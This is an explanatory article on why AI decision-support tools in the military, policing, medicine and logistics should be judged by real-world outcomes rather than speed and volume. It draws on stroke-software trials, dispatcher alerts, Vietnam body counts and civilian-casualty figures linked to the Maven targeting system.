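# Judging AI decision support by outcomes rather than speed and volume

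## What does it mean to judge a decision aid by its outcomes?

A decision support tool is software that gives people alerts, rankings, forecasts or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Hospitals, police forces, armies and supply agencies have used such tools for decades. The older ones follow fixed rules, such as a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Many newer ones use machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software finds statistical patterns in large amounts of data. Developers and buyers mostly describe these tools by how fast they work, how much they produce and how often they are right. Judging a tool by its outcomes means asking whether having it improved the results the organisation wanted to change, such as the number of deaths or whether medicines were in stock.

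Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no single clean definition of a military AI decision support system, so they list six functions instead. Such a system takes in data, generates information for particular users, lets those users build their own displays, automates some of the steps that carry out a decision, shares one body of knowledge across a staff, and connects directly to existing systems. The automated steps only just count as "support", because a person still decides but has less time to reconsider before the order goes out. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, worry that "support", "aid" and "assist" all assume that the tool helps, when in their review it sometimes seems to weaken the human role.

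Decision aids are in daily use in all four fields considered here. In military intelligence and targeting, Palantir's Maven Smart System combines sensor reports, imagery and unit positions for the staff who choose targets, and every US combatant command held licences for it by early 2026. In policing, ShotSpotter uses outdoor microphones to detect sounds that resemble gunfire and sends officers an alert with a location. In medicine, the Epic Sepsis Model repeatedly scores hospital inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In logistics, Sierra Leone's government has used a machine-learning tool that forecasts each clinic's need for essential medicines and recommends how to divide the stock.

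### The results chain

A decision aid does not change outcomes on its own. It affects them through a results chain with four links: output, decision, action and outcome. A sepsis tool outputs a warning, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to believe it. If they do, they act by taking blood or starting antibiotics. The outcome is whether the patient recovers or dies.

Most of the usual measures belong to the first link. Accuracy compares a tool's output with the truth, and one common measure of it is precision, the share of the tool's alerts that turn out to be correct. Speed and volume are output measures, which count or time the work itself, such as alerts sent or minutes saved. A process measure lies further along and shows whether people acted differently, for instance whether patients got antibiotics sooner. An outcome is a change in the world that the work is meant to bring about.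 Federal law defines both output and outcome measures for agencies. In the definitions in OpenJurist's *31 USC 1115*, an output measure records "activity or effort", while an outcome measure assesses results against a program's "intended purpose".

| Tool | Output measure | Process measure | Outcome | Harm on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting system | Targets processed per hour | Strikes that commanders order on its suggestions | Enemy attacks stop | Civilians and friendly troops killed |
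| Gunshot detector | Alerts sent | Minutes until officers arrive | Fewer people shot, more of the wounded survive | Needless stops of residents |
| Sepsis warning | Alerts sent, time from test result to alert | Time to antibiotics | Fewer deaths | Antibiotics for people who did not need them |
| Medicine allocation | Forecasts and plans produced | Quantity shipped to each clinic | Patients get the drug | Shortages at clinics that lost stock |

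A correct alert helps a patient only if staff hadn't already noticed the problem, they act on the alert, and the action works. Because some alerts fail at each step, an accurate tool may improve few outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a sepsis tool sends 100 alerts and 40 are correct, but staff had already spotted 30 of those 40 patients. Staff act on the alerts for five of the other ten, and earlier treatment saves one in 20 of the patients who receive it. The tool then saves one life for every 400 alerts, 240 of which are false alarms. If the developer raises precision (the share of alerts that are correct) from 40% to 50%, but staff had already noticed the ten additional patients, the tool saves no more lives.

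The decision link can fail because people trust the aid too little or too much. People who have seen too many false alarms stop reading the alerts. Others accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 2025 report on military decision support, CSET tells commanders to train for it. Improving one link can also just move the bottleneck to another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who are enthusiastic about Maven, point out that faster targeting means artillery units will run out of ammunition quickly unless resupply speeds up too.

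### Performance, effectiveness and surrogates

US joint doctrine has long separated measures of performance from measures of effectiveness. ALSSA's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual shared by five services, quotes the official definitions. A measure of performance is "an indicator to gauge how well an action is executed", while a measure of effectiveness tracks change in the state of a system by comparing observations over time. In shorthand, performance asks "Are we doing things right?" and effectiveness asks "Are we doing the right things?" Around a contested city, for example, the number of friendly sorties against approved targets measures performance, and the number of enemy combat patrols measures effectiveness.

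ALSSA gives three reasons why completing a task proves little about its effect: the force may have chosen the wrong task, it may have done the right task badly, or the enemy may have found a counter. It also says that measures of performance are typically simple to choose and measures of effectiveness hard. The Joint Staff's *Commander's Handbook for Assessment Planning and Execution* (2011), which is guidance and not approved doctrine, likewise says, "Amassing statistics is easy."

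By this standard, the best-known claim for Maven, that 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that took 2,000 people in 2003, is about performance. It describes how much labor the work took, not what the strikes achieved.

A measure of effectiveness can still be only an indirect sign of an outcome. One of ALSSA's examples is the monthly number of tips to a hotline. More tips might mean that residents trust the local forces more, or that there are more insurgents to report. The staff has to infer the outcome and may infer it wrongly.

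Medical researchers call a measure they use in place of a clinical outcome a surrogate. The US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health, in a glossary that NCBI hosts, define a clinical outcome as one that reflects how a person "feels, functions or survives". Under the official definition, which ACRP's *Surrogate Endpoint* reproduces, a surrogate does not itself measure the benefit of interest, but researchers expect it to predict that benefit. HTA Glossary's *surrogate endpoint* gives blood pressure as an example. Patients have no direct interest in the number, but high pressure raises the risk of strokes and heart attacks, and waiting for those in a trial could take many years.

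A measure from any link of the chain can become a surrogate if people use it in place of the outcome they care about. Time to antibiotics is a process measure, but it becomes a surrogate when a hospital reports it instead of deaths. Targets per hour becomes one when a general cites it as evidence that a war is going well. Surrogates are often sensible, and researchers can test whether a particular one is reliable.

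*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) recounts that after the Normandy landings in 1944, American commanders could judge progress by ground taken and Germans killed or captured, because both led towards victory. The war in Vietnam had no clear front line, so ground taken no longer indicated success.

The American command in Vietnam hoped to kill communist troops faster than the other side could replace them, so it counted bodies. Officers who reported low counts hurt their chances of promotion. Edwin Moïse describes in *The War in Numbers* (2024) how many officers inflated the figures by including dead civilians or inventing numbers. In 1974 the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed the Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied called the counts "often inflated" (Jones, 2026). One general said he shuddered to think "how many of our soldiers were killed on a body-counting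 mission" (History News Network, *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*).

The body count was never the only measure. Daddis calls the belief that it was an inaccurate simplification, and War on the Rocks, drawing on Daddis's work, puts the number of metrics that the command collected at more than 180. Moïse argues that the overall figure for enemy losses may not have been too high, because false counts roughly balanced the many dead whom nobody could find after artillery fire, air strikes or disease. If so, the Americans lost the war even though their total was about right. Better counting would not have fixed that, since the weak assumption was that enemy deaths would lead to enemy surrender.

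Judging performance by counts did harm even when the counts were honest. In 1964 American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month, and the patrols moved to crowded fishing grounds, away from waters where they were more likely to spot insurgents.

### Compared with what?

Even a well-chosen outcome can't be used to judge a tool without something to compare it with. ALSSA advises staffs to record a baseline before an operation starts. If a unit takes over a border that proxy forces have attacked for two years, the records of those two years are the baseline, and the staff measures change from there. Measuring this way is much better than having no baseline, but it treats every change after the start as if the operation had caused it.

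Judging a decision aid by its outcomes requires an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the tool. Suppose police in a town with 1,000 burglaries a year buy a prediction tool, and the next year burglaries fall by 10% to 900. Over the same year, burglaries fall by 12% in similar towns that have no tool. The best guess for this town without the tool is therefore 880 burglaries, 20 fewer than the police recorded. The fall would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because of mild weather, better locks or a stronger job market.

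The town has no sign that the tool helped, but the gap of 20 burglaries does not show that it did harm. If burglaries happen independently of one another, a yearly count near 900 typically varies by about 30 (its square root) through chance alone, so a gap of 20 is not unusual. A before-and-after comparison can also make a useful tool look harmful, as it might have if burglaries had risen by 5% in the town and by 15% elsewhere. Comparing the town with others is more reliable the more similar they are, so researchers have developed study designs that make the comparison fairer.

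### Whose outcome?

Somebody also has to choose which final outcome counts. An artillery commander may want the enemy's guns silent by the end of the week, while a woman who lives next to those guns wants her family alive. A single strike can silence the guns and kill her family. A taxpayer far away may want the war to end, or at least to know what the money bought. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Embracing the Fog of War*, a review of a RAND study of wartime metrics, treats informing taxpayers as one of the two purposes of assessing a war, along with guiding strategists.

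People inside the organisation may not agree on its objectives either. In Kinnard's survey, 68% of the generals who replied thought the war's objectives had been less clear than they might have been, or fuzzy enough to need rethinking as the war went on. No measure of effectiveness could have shown whether they were winning, because they did not agree on what winning meant.

For evaluation, a mission outcome is the result the organisation exists to achieve, together with any harm done in pursuing it. The Joint Staff's handbook tells planners to develop measures for undesired effects as early as for desired ones. For military tools, IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* names American troops, allied forces and civilians as the people whom weak safeguards put at risk. The people at risk from a hospital's or police force's tools would be different, and they rarely write the evaluation.

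Even the amount of harm is disputed. The US-led coalition that fought in Iraq and Syria estimates that it killed 1,437 civilians. Airwars' *US-led Coalition in Iraq & Syria*, which draws on local reports as well as the coalition's own confirmations, gives a range of 8,220 to 13,294. Airwars also lists 34,790 coalition strikes, which works out to one civilian death for every 24 strikes by the coalition's estimate and one for every three or four by Airwars' range.

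Sometimes people disagree about who counts as a civilian. The Pentagon reported no civilian deaths from its repeated strikes on boats around the Caribbean, while a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft put the number above 100 for 2025 alone. If an evaluator chooses between such counts only after the results are in, that choice in effect decides the verdict.

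## When do speed and volume lead to better results?

Speed and volume improve results when delay or a shortage of leads causes the harm and the people who act on a tool's output have the capacity to act on more of it. Stroke care meets the first condition about as well as any field. Even there, researchers have found it much easier to show that a tool saves minutes than that patients recover better.

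### The case for output measures

Judging a tool by its output is quick and easy. A hospital can log when a scan finished and when treatment began for almost every patient. Recovery takes longer to judge, because doctors usually score a stroke patient's disability after about three months, when most patients have gone home and staff have to track them down. *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest evaluation so far of AI software for stroke scans. The evaluation could not use disability at six months as an outcome, because the national stroke register held it for only 22.6% of patients.

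Output measures can also quickly rule out a benefit, though they are worse at proving one. If nobody opens a tool's alerts, no patient can benefit from them, and a manager can see that in the first week.

Saving labour can be a goal in itself. In breast screening, for example, AI that takes over part of the reading frees radiologists for other work, so it is worth having even if no patient does better, as long as it misses no more cancers. Somebody still has to check that the results got no worse, and the organisation has to use the freed hours. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, a paper on military decision support, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn that assumptions about speed and staffing can push commanders to "do more with less", which leads to hasty decisions.

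In some tasks, delay itself causes harm. In one severe kind of stroke, a clot blocks a large artery and brain tissue dies until doctors restore blood flow. Someone whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes. A gunshot victim may bleed to death, which is part of the argument for gunshot sensors. In these cases managers can reasonably track speed, provided that the minutes saved lead to more recoveries.

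### What makes a surrogate valid

A manager who reports minutes in place of recoveries is using the minutes as a surrogate. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, quotes his definition, which requires that a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome.

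The tool has to change the surrogate, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. The tool's whole effect on the outcome must also pass through the surrogate. For example, if the surrogate is time to treatment, a doctor who knows a patient's time to treatment should not be able to predict the patient's outcome any better by learning whether the hospital had the tool.

The hardest requirement for a surrogate is that it capture the whole effect of the intervention. Take two similar stroke patients who both start treatment 90 minutes after arrival, one in a hospital with an AI alert and one in a hospital without it. If time to treatment is a valid surrogate for judging the alert, they have the same chance of recovery. The surrogate would fail if the alert rushed doctors into operating on people who could not benefit, because treatment times would improve while patients did worse. It would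 also fail if the alert caught patients whom staff would otherwise have missed. Without the alert, those patients would have had no treatment time, so an average of treatment times would not reflect their benefit.

A correlation between a surrogate, such as speed, and an outcome does not show that improving the surrogate will improve the outcome. Hospitals that treat stroke quickly may also have better nurses, and buying faster software does not improve a hospital's nursing.

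Hardly any surrogate could meet Prentice's criteria in full. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard "very high, and probably unrealistic", and a 2024 guideline for trial reports, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". The usual statistical check is also weak. According to *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, the last criterion counts as met if the treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer statistically significant after researchers adjust for the surrogate. In a small study, almost any effect can lose significance. The criteria are more useful as questions to ask about a particular tool than as a pass-or-fail test.

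### Minutes saved and patients helped

Doctors treat strokes caused by a blocked large artery with thrombectomy, pulling the clot out with a device threaded through a blood vessel, usually from the groin. Good evidence links earlier thrombectomy with less disability. *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)* (Legere, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) pooled five studies of patients treated within six hours. Each hour saved between the start of the stroke and the start of the procedure raised the odds of functional independence at 90 days, meaning that patients could look after their own affairs without help, by 22–25%. In two of the five studies, the share of patients who were independent rose by a little over five percentage points for each hour saved.

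Those studies followed ordinary patients and did not randomise anyone to wait, so part of the gap may reflect who gets treated early. *Treatment time metrics and functional outcomes after endovascular thrombectomy* (2026) found only a modest link in routine practice after adjusting for stroke severity.

The benefit of speed may also depend on which artery is blocked. *Time to Endovascular Treatment and Clinical Outcome in Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2025) found that each 15 minutes of delay cut the odds of independence by about 9% when the clot was in a large vessel. It found no sign that delay mattered for clots in the M2 segment, a branch further along, but it included only 94 such patients and the uncertainty is wide.

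The best experiment on an AI tool is reported in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, by Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023). The software reads a scan of the brain's arteries in less than five minutes on average and, if it detects a large blockage, alerts the stroke team's phones. The team can also view the images and message each other in the app. The researchers ran a stepped-wedge trial, a cluster trial in which every hospital eventually gets the tool but on different dates. They switched on the alerts at four Houston-area hospitals one at a time, about six weeks apart. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had so many trainees to prepare. This design matters because hospitals were already trying to speed up stroke care, and in a simple before-and-after study, any gains from that work would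 have looked like effects of the software.

Among 243 patients, the software cut the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy by 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). At 90 days, 42% of the patients treated with the software were independent, compared with 32% of those treated earlier. The trial was so small that chance could easily have produced this difference. After adjustment, the confidence interval ran from less than half the odds of independence with the software to four times the odds.

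The trial was very unlikely to show whether saving 11 minutes improves patients' outcomes. If each hour saved raises the share of patients who are independent by five percentage points, 11 minutes would raise it by about one. An ordinary randomised trial would need roughly 69,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 32% to 33%. The strongest practical argument for using minutes as a surrogate is that a few hundred patients are enough to measure them. However, the benefit to patients then has to be inferred from other studies.

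The death rate fell from 31% to 13%, which is harder to explain. Saving 11 minutes cannot plausibly cause a fall that large. If the software did cause it, most of the benefit came from something other than faster treatment, and time to treatment fails Prentice's last condition. More likely, the patients treated before and after the switch-on differed. Afterward, fewer had a blocked internal carotid artery, which tends to go with a higher risk of death, and fewer had serious bleeding in the brain, though neither difference was statistically significant. The trial also counted only people who had a thrombectomy, so any change in whom doctors chose to treat would have changed the death rate too.

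Later studies have mostly also found faster care but no clear gain for patients. Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, followed 970 thrombectomy patients in western Sweden. The median time from scan to procedure fell from 47 minutes in the year before the region introduced its software to 35 minutes in the second year after, but patients' outcomes did not change significantly. The study had no control group, and the researchers calculated that their sample could detect only a much larger benefit than saving 12 minutes would be likely to bring.

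In Catalonia, the AI software may not have been what saved time. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) compared 265 patients whom two smaller hospitals transferred to a specialist centre before and after those hospitals got an AI tool. With the tool, the hospitals did not request an ambulance any sooner after a patient arrived. Thrombectomy started about 31 minutes sooner, probably because the smaller hospitals had begun to scan the arteries themselves (81% of patients, up from 28%), so the specialist centre repeated fewer scans. Disability at 90 days was the same in both groups.

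The English results are more encouraging, although they come from an observational study. Nagaratnam and colleagues compared 26 hospitals that jointly adopted AI stroke software with the country's other 81. The share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy rose from 2.3% to 4.6% in the 26 hospitals and from 1.6% to 2.6% in the others. By the end, 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals were also using AI software, which may have hidden part of its effect. Within the 26 hospitals, patients whose scans went through the software left for a specialist centre a median of 64 minutes sooner. Slightly more of them were independent at discharge, 47.1% against 45.6%, and the same share died in hospital.

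Doctors used the software for only 54% of patients, though, and those patients were healthier before their strokes than the others. In some hospitals, staff may have had to send scans to the software by hand, so they may have chosen patients they already hoped to treat. Some of the researchers work for the vendor, although independent evaluators and clinicians ran the analysis. If the rise in thrombectomies is real, the main benefit is that more patients got the treatment, which an average treatment time would not show.

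Health systems adopted this kind of software before better evidence was available. The US Medicare programme began paying hospitals extra for it in 2021. According to NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025), every stroke centre in England had it by the summer of 2024, more than a year before the study came out.

Researchers can measure outcomes directly if they recruit enough patients. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomised 77 Chinese hospitals and enrolled 21,603 stroke patients. Patients in hospitals with the decision support system had fewer new vascular events, such as a second stroke, over three months. BMJ Group describes the system as covering hospital treatment and the prevention of further strokes, so its benefit did not necessarily come from speed.

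### Where the results chain breaks

A delay at any step after the tool's output can cancel the time it saves. The main hospital in western Sweden saved no clear amount of time overall, but during working hours the median time from scan to procedure fell from 29 to 25 minutes by the second year. At night and at weekends, the only thrombectomy team was on call from home and had up to half an hour to come in, so a quicker reading of the scan probably just meant a longer wait for the team. The smaller hospitals saved time at all hours, perhaps because the team could travel while the ambulance brought the patient. These are small subgroups, and Karlsson and colleagues call the comparisons exploratory, but the pattern is consistent with a bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which a tool that flagged brain bleeds did not speed up radiologists'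 reports.

Higher volume can make a bottleneck worse if precision falls at the same time. Suppose an agency checks 100 leads a week, of which 20% are good, and finds 20 good ones. It then buys a tool that produces 300 leads a week, of which 10% are good. Its staff can still check only 100, so they now find about 10 good ones.

| | Leads a week | Good leads among them | Leads checked | Good leads found | Checks spent on bad leads |
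|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| With the tool, unranked | 300 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| With the tool, ranked | 300 | 30 | 100 | 25 | 75 |

If the staff check leads in no particular order, they find about 10 good ones, half as many as before, even though the tool has raised the number of good leads from 20 to 30. To get back to 20 they would have to check 200 leads, which takes twice the staff. If the tool ranks its leads and puts 25 of the good ones in the top 100, the same staff find all 25. The ranking has to put at least 20 good leads in the top 100 for the agency to find as many as it did before.

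Leads tripled in both cases, so counting leads would not distinguish them, but counting the checked leads that turned out to be good would. Even that count doesn't measure outcomes, since a good lead may come to nothing. If each bad lead means that police stop an innocent person, the last column matters as much as the one before it.

Precision tends to fall when an organisation uses a tool on more cases, because usually a smaller share of the extra cases should be flagged. The software in the Catalan study flags 87.2% of large blockages on a plain brain scan and correctly clears 87.7% of patients without one. If 40% of patients have a blockage, roughly the share among those the hospitals transferred, 83% of its alerts are right. If 11% do, the share Olive-Gadea and colleagues give as typical of broader use, 47% of the same software's alerts are right.

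### When people ignore good advice

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a test by Copenhagen's emergency service between September 2018 and December 2019. A machine-learning model analysed emergency calls and estimated, every second, the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. Whenever the model identified a suspected cardiac arrest, a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert.

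The model caught 85.0% of cardiac arrests across 169,049 calls, while the dispatchers caught 77.5%. But its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' performance. In the 654 randomised calls that were genuine arrests, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes either way, although the alert came roughly 20 seconds earlier. They also did not start coaching callers through chest compressions significantly more often when they saw an alert.

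Part of the explanation is that the model mostly flagged calls that also made the dispatcher suspicious, so the alerts could have added only about one in ten true arrests. Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions, so dispatchers also had reason to discount the alerts.

Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest. That might be worthwhile, since each of those 54 callers could have started compressions sooner. It depends on how many ambulances the city can spare and how many of the 54 patients would have lived, neither of which the trial measured. The researchers suggest studying whether more training would make dispatchers follow the alerts, but training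 would not make the alerts more precise.

Doctors have shown a similar reluctance. In Catalonia the protocol encouraged neurologists to transfer patients based on the software's reading of a plain scan, without waiting for a scan of the arteries, but they ordered more artery scans instead. Olive-Gadea and colleagues conclude that clinicians preferred evidence they could see for themselves. The software gave only a "high" or "low" probability, with nothing to verify, whereas neurologists could look for the blockage on an artery scan.

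### When people trust the tool too much

Automation bias is the opposite failure. Probasco and colleagues warn that untrained users may defer to a system even against their own judgement, especially in tasks that combine large amounts of data, where people tend to think computers are better. They also cite research in which the justifications that language models invent for their answers made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, so fluent explanations may make the bias worse.

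Suppose a tool gives the right recommendation 90 times in 100, and a person reviews each one. A careful reviewer who catches eight of the ten errors raises the total to 98 correct decisions, while a hurried one who catches two raises it to 92. Working faster encourages hurried review, because checking takes time and most checks find no error.

An organisation can't detect this from how often its staff agree with the tool. The hurried reviewer accepts 98 of the 100 recommendations, but so would a perfect reviewer if the tool were wrong only twice. To tell the two apart, managers have to learn which recommendations were wrong, for instance by inserting some known errors and counting how many the staff catch.

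Training people not to ignore correct advice can make them follow more wrong advice, and vice versa. A dispatcher trained to obey every alert will miss fewer cardiac arrests but send more ambulances that aren't needed. People need to follow the tool more when it is right and less when it is wrong, and they can do that only if they have some way to tell the difference, such as an image they can examine.

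### Actions that fail and errors that multiply

Staff may act at once on a correct alert, and the action may still do nothing. If earlier treatment makes no difference to patients with M2 clots, as the 2025 figures tentatively suggest, software that gets them treated sooner improves the hospital's times but leaves them no better off. M2 clots made up 21% of the Houston patients. A gunshot sensor has the same problem when it brings officers two minutes sooner to a street where nobody is left. Improving the tool cannot fix this, so an organisation should find out whether the action works before paying to speed it up.

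Making decisions faster can also mean making more mistakes. An office that makes 50 decisions a day and gets 4% wrong makes two errors a day. If a tool raises that to 200 decisions and the error rate stays at 4%, the office makes eight errors a day, affecting four times as many people.

Repeated errors are worse than scattered ones. Models tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. Probasco and colleagues note that models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. If a tool starts to mislabel one kind of case and staff take a day to notice, the faster office will have acted on four times as many mislabeled cases by then.

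Probasco and colleagues argue that a military should match the speed and number of its decisions to the quality of the process behind them and to the risk. Whether people can undo an error also matters. A dispatcher can call back an ambulance that isn't needed, but a commander using a targeting system such as Maven cannot undo a strike on the wrong house.

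## What has been measured about AI-assisted military targeting?

Most public figures on AI-assisted targeting measure output. A few describe how often software recognises objects correctly, and one analysis follows civilian deaths before and after an AI tool arrived. No public study appears to compare the outcomes of a campaign that used such a tool with those of a similar campaign that didn't. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the Pentagon nonetheless decided in March 2026 to make Maven a "program of record", a formally approved programme in its budget. For 2027 it has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system.

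### What Maven does

Maven displays data from many sources on a single map. Image-recognition models search the drone video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target. A person checks the label and picks a target, and the software then ranks the aircraft or batteries that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel needed. The user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models, added later, answer questions about the data in plain English.

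Much of the saving is in clerical work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, the programme behind the software, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, Maven could improve decisions without making them faster, by freeing up analysts' time. The headline numbers don't show whether staff use that time for closer analysis or for more targets.

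### Where the headline numbers come from

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that a 20-person Maven cell matched the performance of the Iraq war's 2,000-person time-critical targeting cell, which had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. The paper is a CSET case study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven with private companies. Probasco's team watched one exercise in June 2023 and interviewed people who had worked on the system.

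The Iraq cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who was trying to hide. The 18th Airborne was practising in Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series that starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco considers it inappropriate to publish details of Maven's use while the system is in operation, and the comparison includes neither the number of targets nor an error rate for either cell. An exercise can only partly show whether the 18th Airborne's small cell chose targets as well as the Iraq cell, because staff mistakes in an exercise don't kill civilians.

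Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting targets they dismissed as well as targets they chose. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a 2025 speech by Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that supplies Maven's image-recognition models, and reports 1,000 decisions an hour as something Maven could already do. Whitworth also said that the 20-person team had exceeded the 2003 cell, whereas Probasco had written that the team matched it. Maven may have improved in between, but Airwars mentions no test to support either statement.

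A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no breaks.

Israel's war in Gaza gives some idea of how fast people can review AI-generated targets. The Israeli military has used a platform called the Gospel to generate possible targets, so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Another tool, Lavender, at one stage marked 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas. One anonymous Israeli intelligence source told reporters of spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except a "stamp of approval". At that rate one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, though other reviewers may have taken longer. Here too, the public figures are counts and times. There is no official record of harm to compare them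 with because, according to Airwars, Israel has never officially acknowledged killing civilians in AI-assisted strikes.

The best-known figure comes from the first day of the Iran war, 28 February 2026. CSIS says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what it considers possible before Maven, but does not show how it estimated the earlier capacity. An anonymous official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits image recognition with a tenfold gain and language models with a further fivefold gain. Those gains are in the speed of targeting, not the number of targets struck in a day.

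The number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft, ships and missiles a force has within range. Staff had also prepared at least some of the targets in advance. A letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, released by Senator Kaine's office (2026), refers to "preselected lists of targets in Iran" for the opening strikes. The first-day count is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Maven finds new targets. Accounts also differ on what the figure of 1,000 counts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the AI suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while CSIS refers to targets struck.

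Probasco's study also shows how efficiency came to be treated as success. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne, judged the developers by "mission achievement" instead of software milestones, and Probasco explains the phrase in brackets as "the efficiency of targeting". This was a sensible rule for a software project because the developers could change their plans freely as long as the staff's work improved, but efficiency measures only output.

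### Accuracy in tests and in the field

Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

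A weak detector can still help people who check its work if it notices things they would have missed, but even its correct detections can lead to harm. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American sensors watched the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that he and the two men, his friends, were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the detection was correct and the mistake came at the next link of the results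 chain, when somebody misidentified the vehicle.

The US Air Force's DASH experiments come closer to a fair comparison than Scarlet Dragon does. Battle managers work through simulated air-battle problems with and without AI software that proposes courses of action, so evaluators can compare how long they take and judge whether their plans are workable. That judgement is also a surrogate for outcomes, since nobody carries out the plans against an enemy who reacts.

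### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

The closest thing to an outcome study covers Somalia, where US forces had been fighting the armed group al-Shabaab for over a decade when Maven's image recognition reached a US base in December 2017. Shabibi wrote the article for Airwars, and The Intercept also published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). It compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

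| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Even at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. Airwars counted at least 79, and the other 19 extra deaths correspond to a higher death rate per strike.

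How the extra deaths divide between more strikes and deadlier strikes depends on the order of the calculation. At the new rate of deaths per strike, the original 64 strikes would have killed about 33 people, eight more than they did, and the 89 additional strikes would account for the other 46 extra deaths. Either way, most of the rise is associated with the number of strikes, which a tool for finding more targets faster would be expected to increase.

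The higher rate may be partly due to chance. Deaths cluster, so a single bad strike can greatly shift a total as small as 25. The share of strikes that hurt anybody is a steadier measure, and it rose from about nine in 64 to about 31 in 153. If the true share had not changed, chance would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four.

Neither part of the rise can be attributed to Maven, because Washington changed the rules of the campaign at about the same time. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. A lower standard of proof would be expected to produce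 more strikes and more mistakes per strike even without new software. So neither the 35 nor the 19 is an estimate of Maven's effect. Maven may have added to the deaths, made no difference, or prevented some that the looser rules would otherwise have caused.

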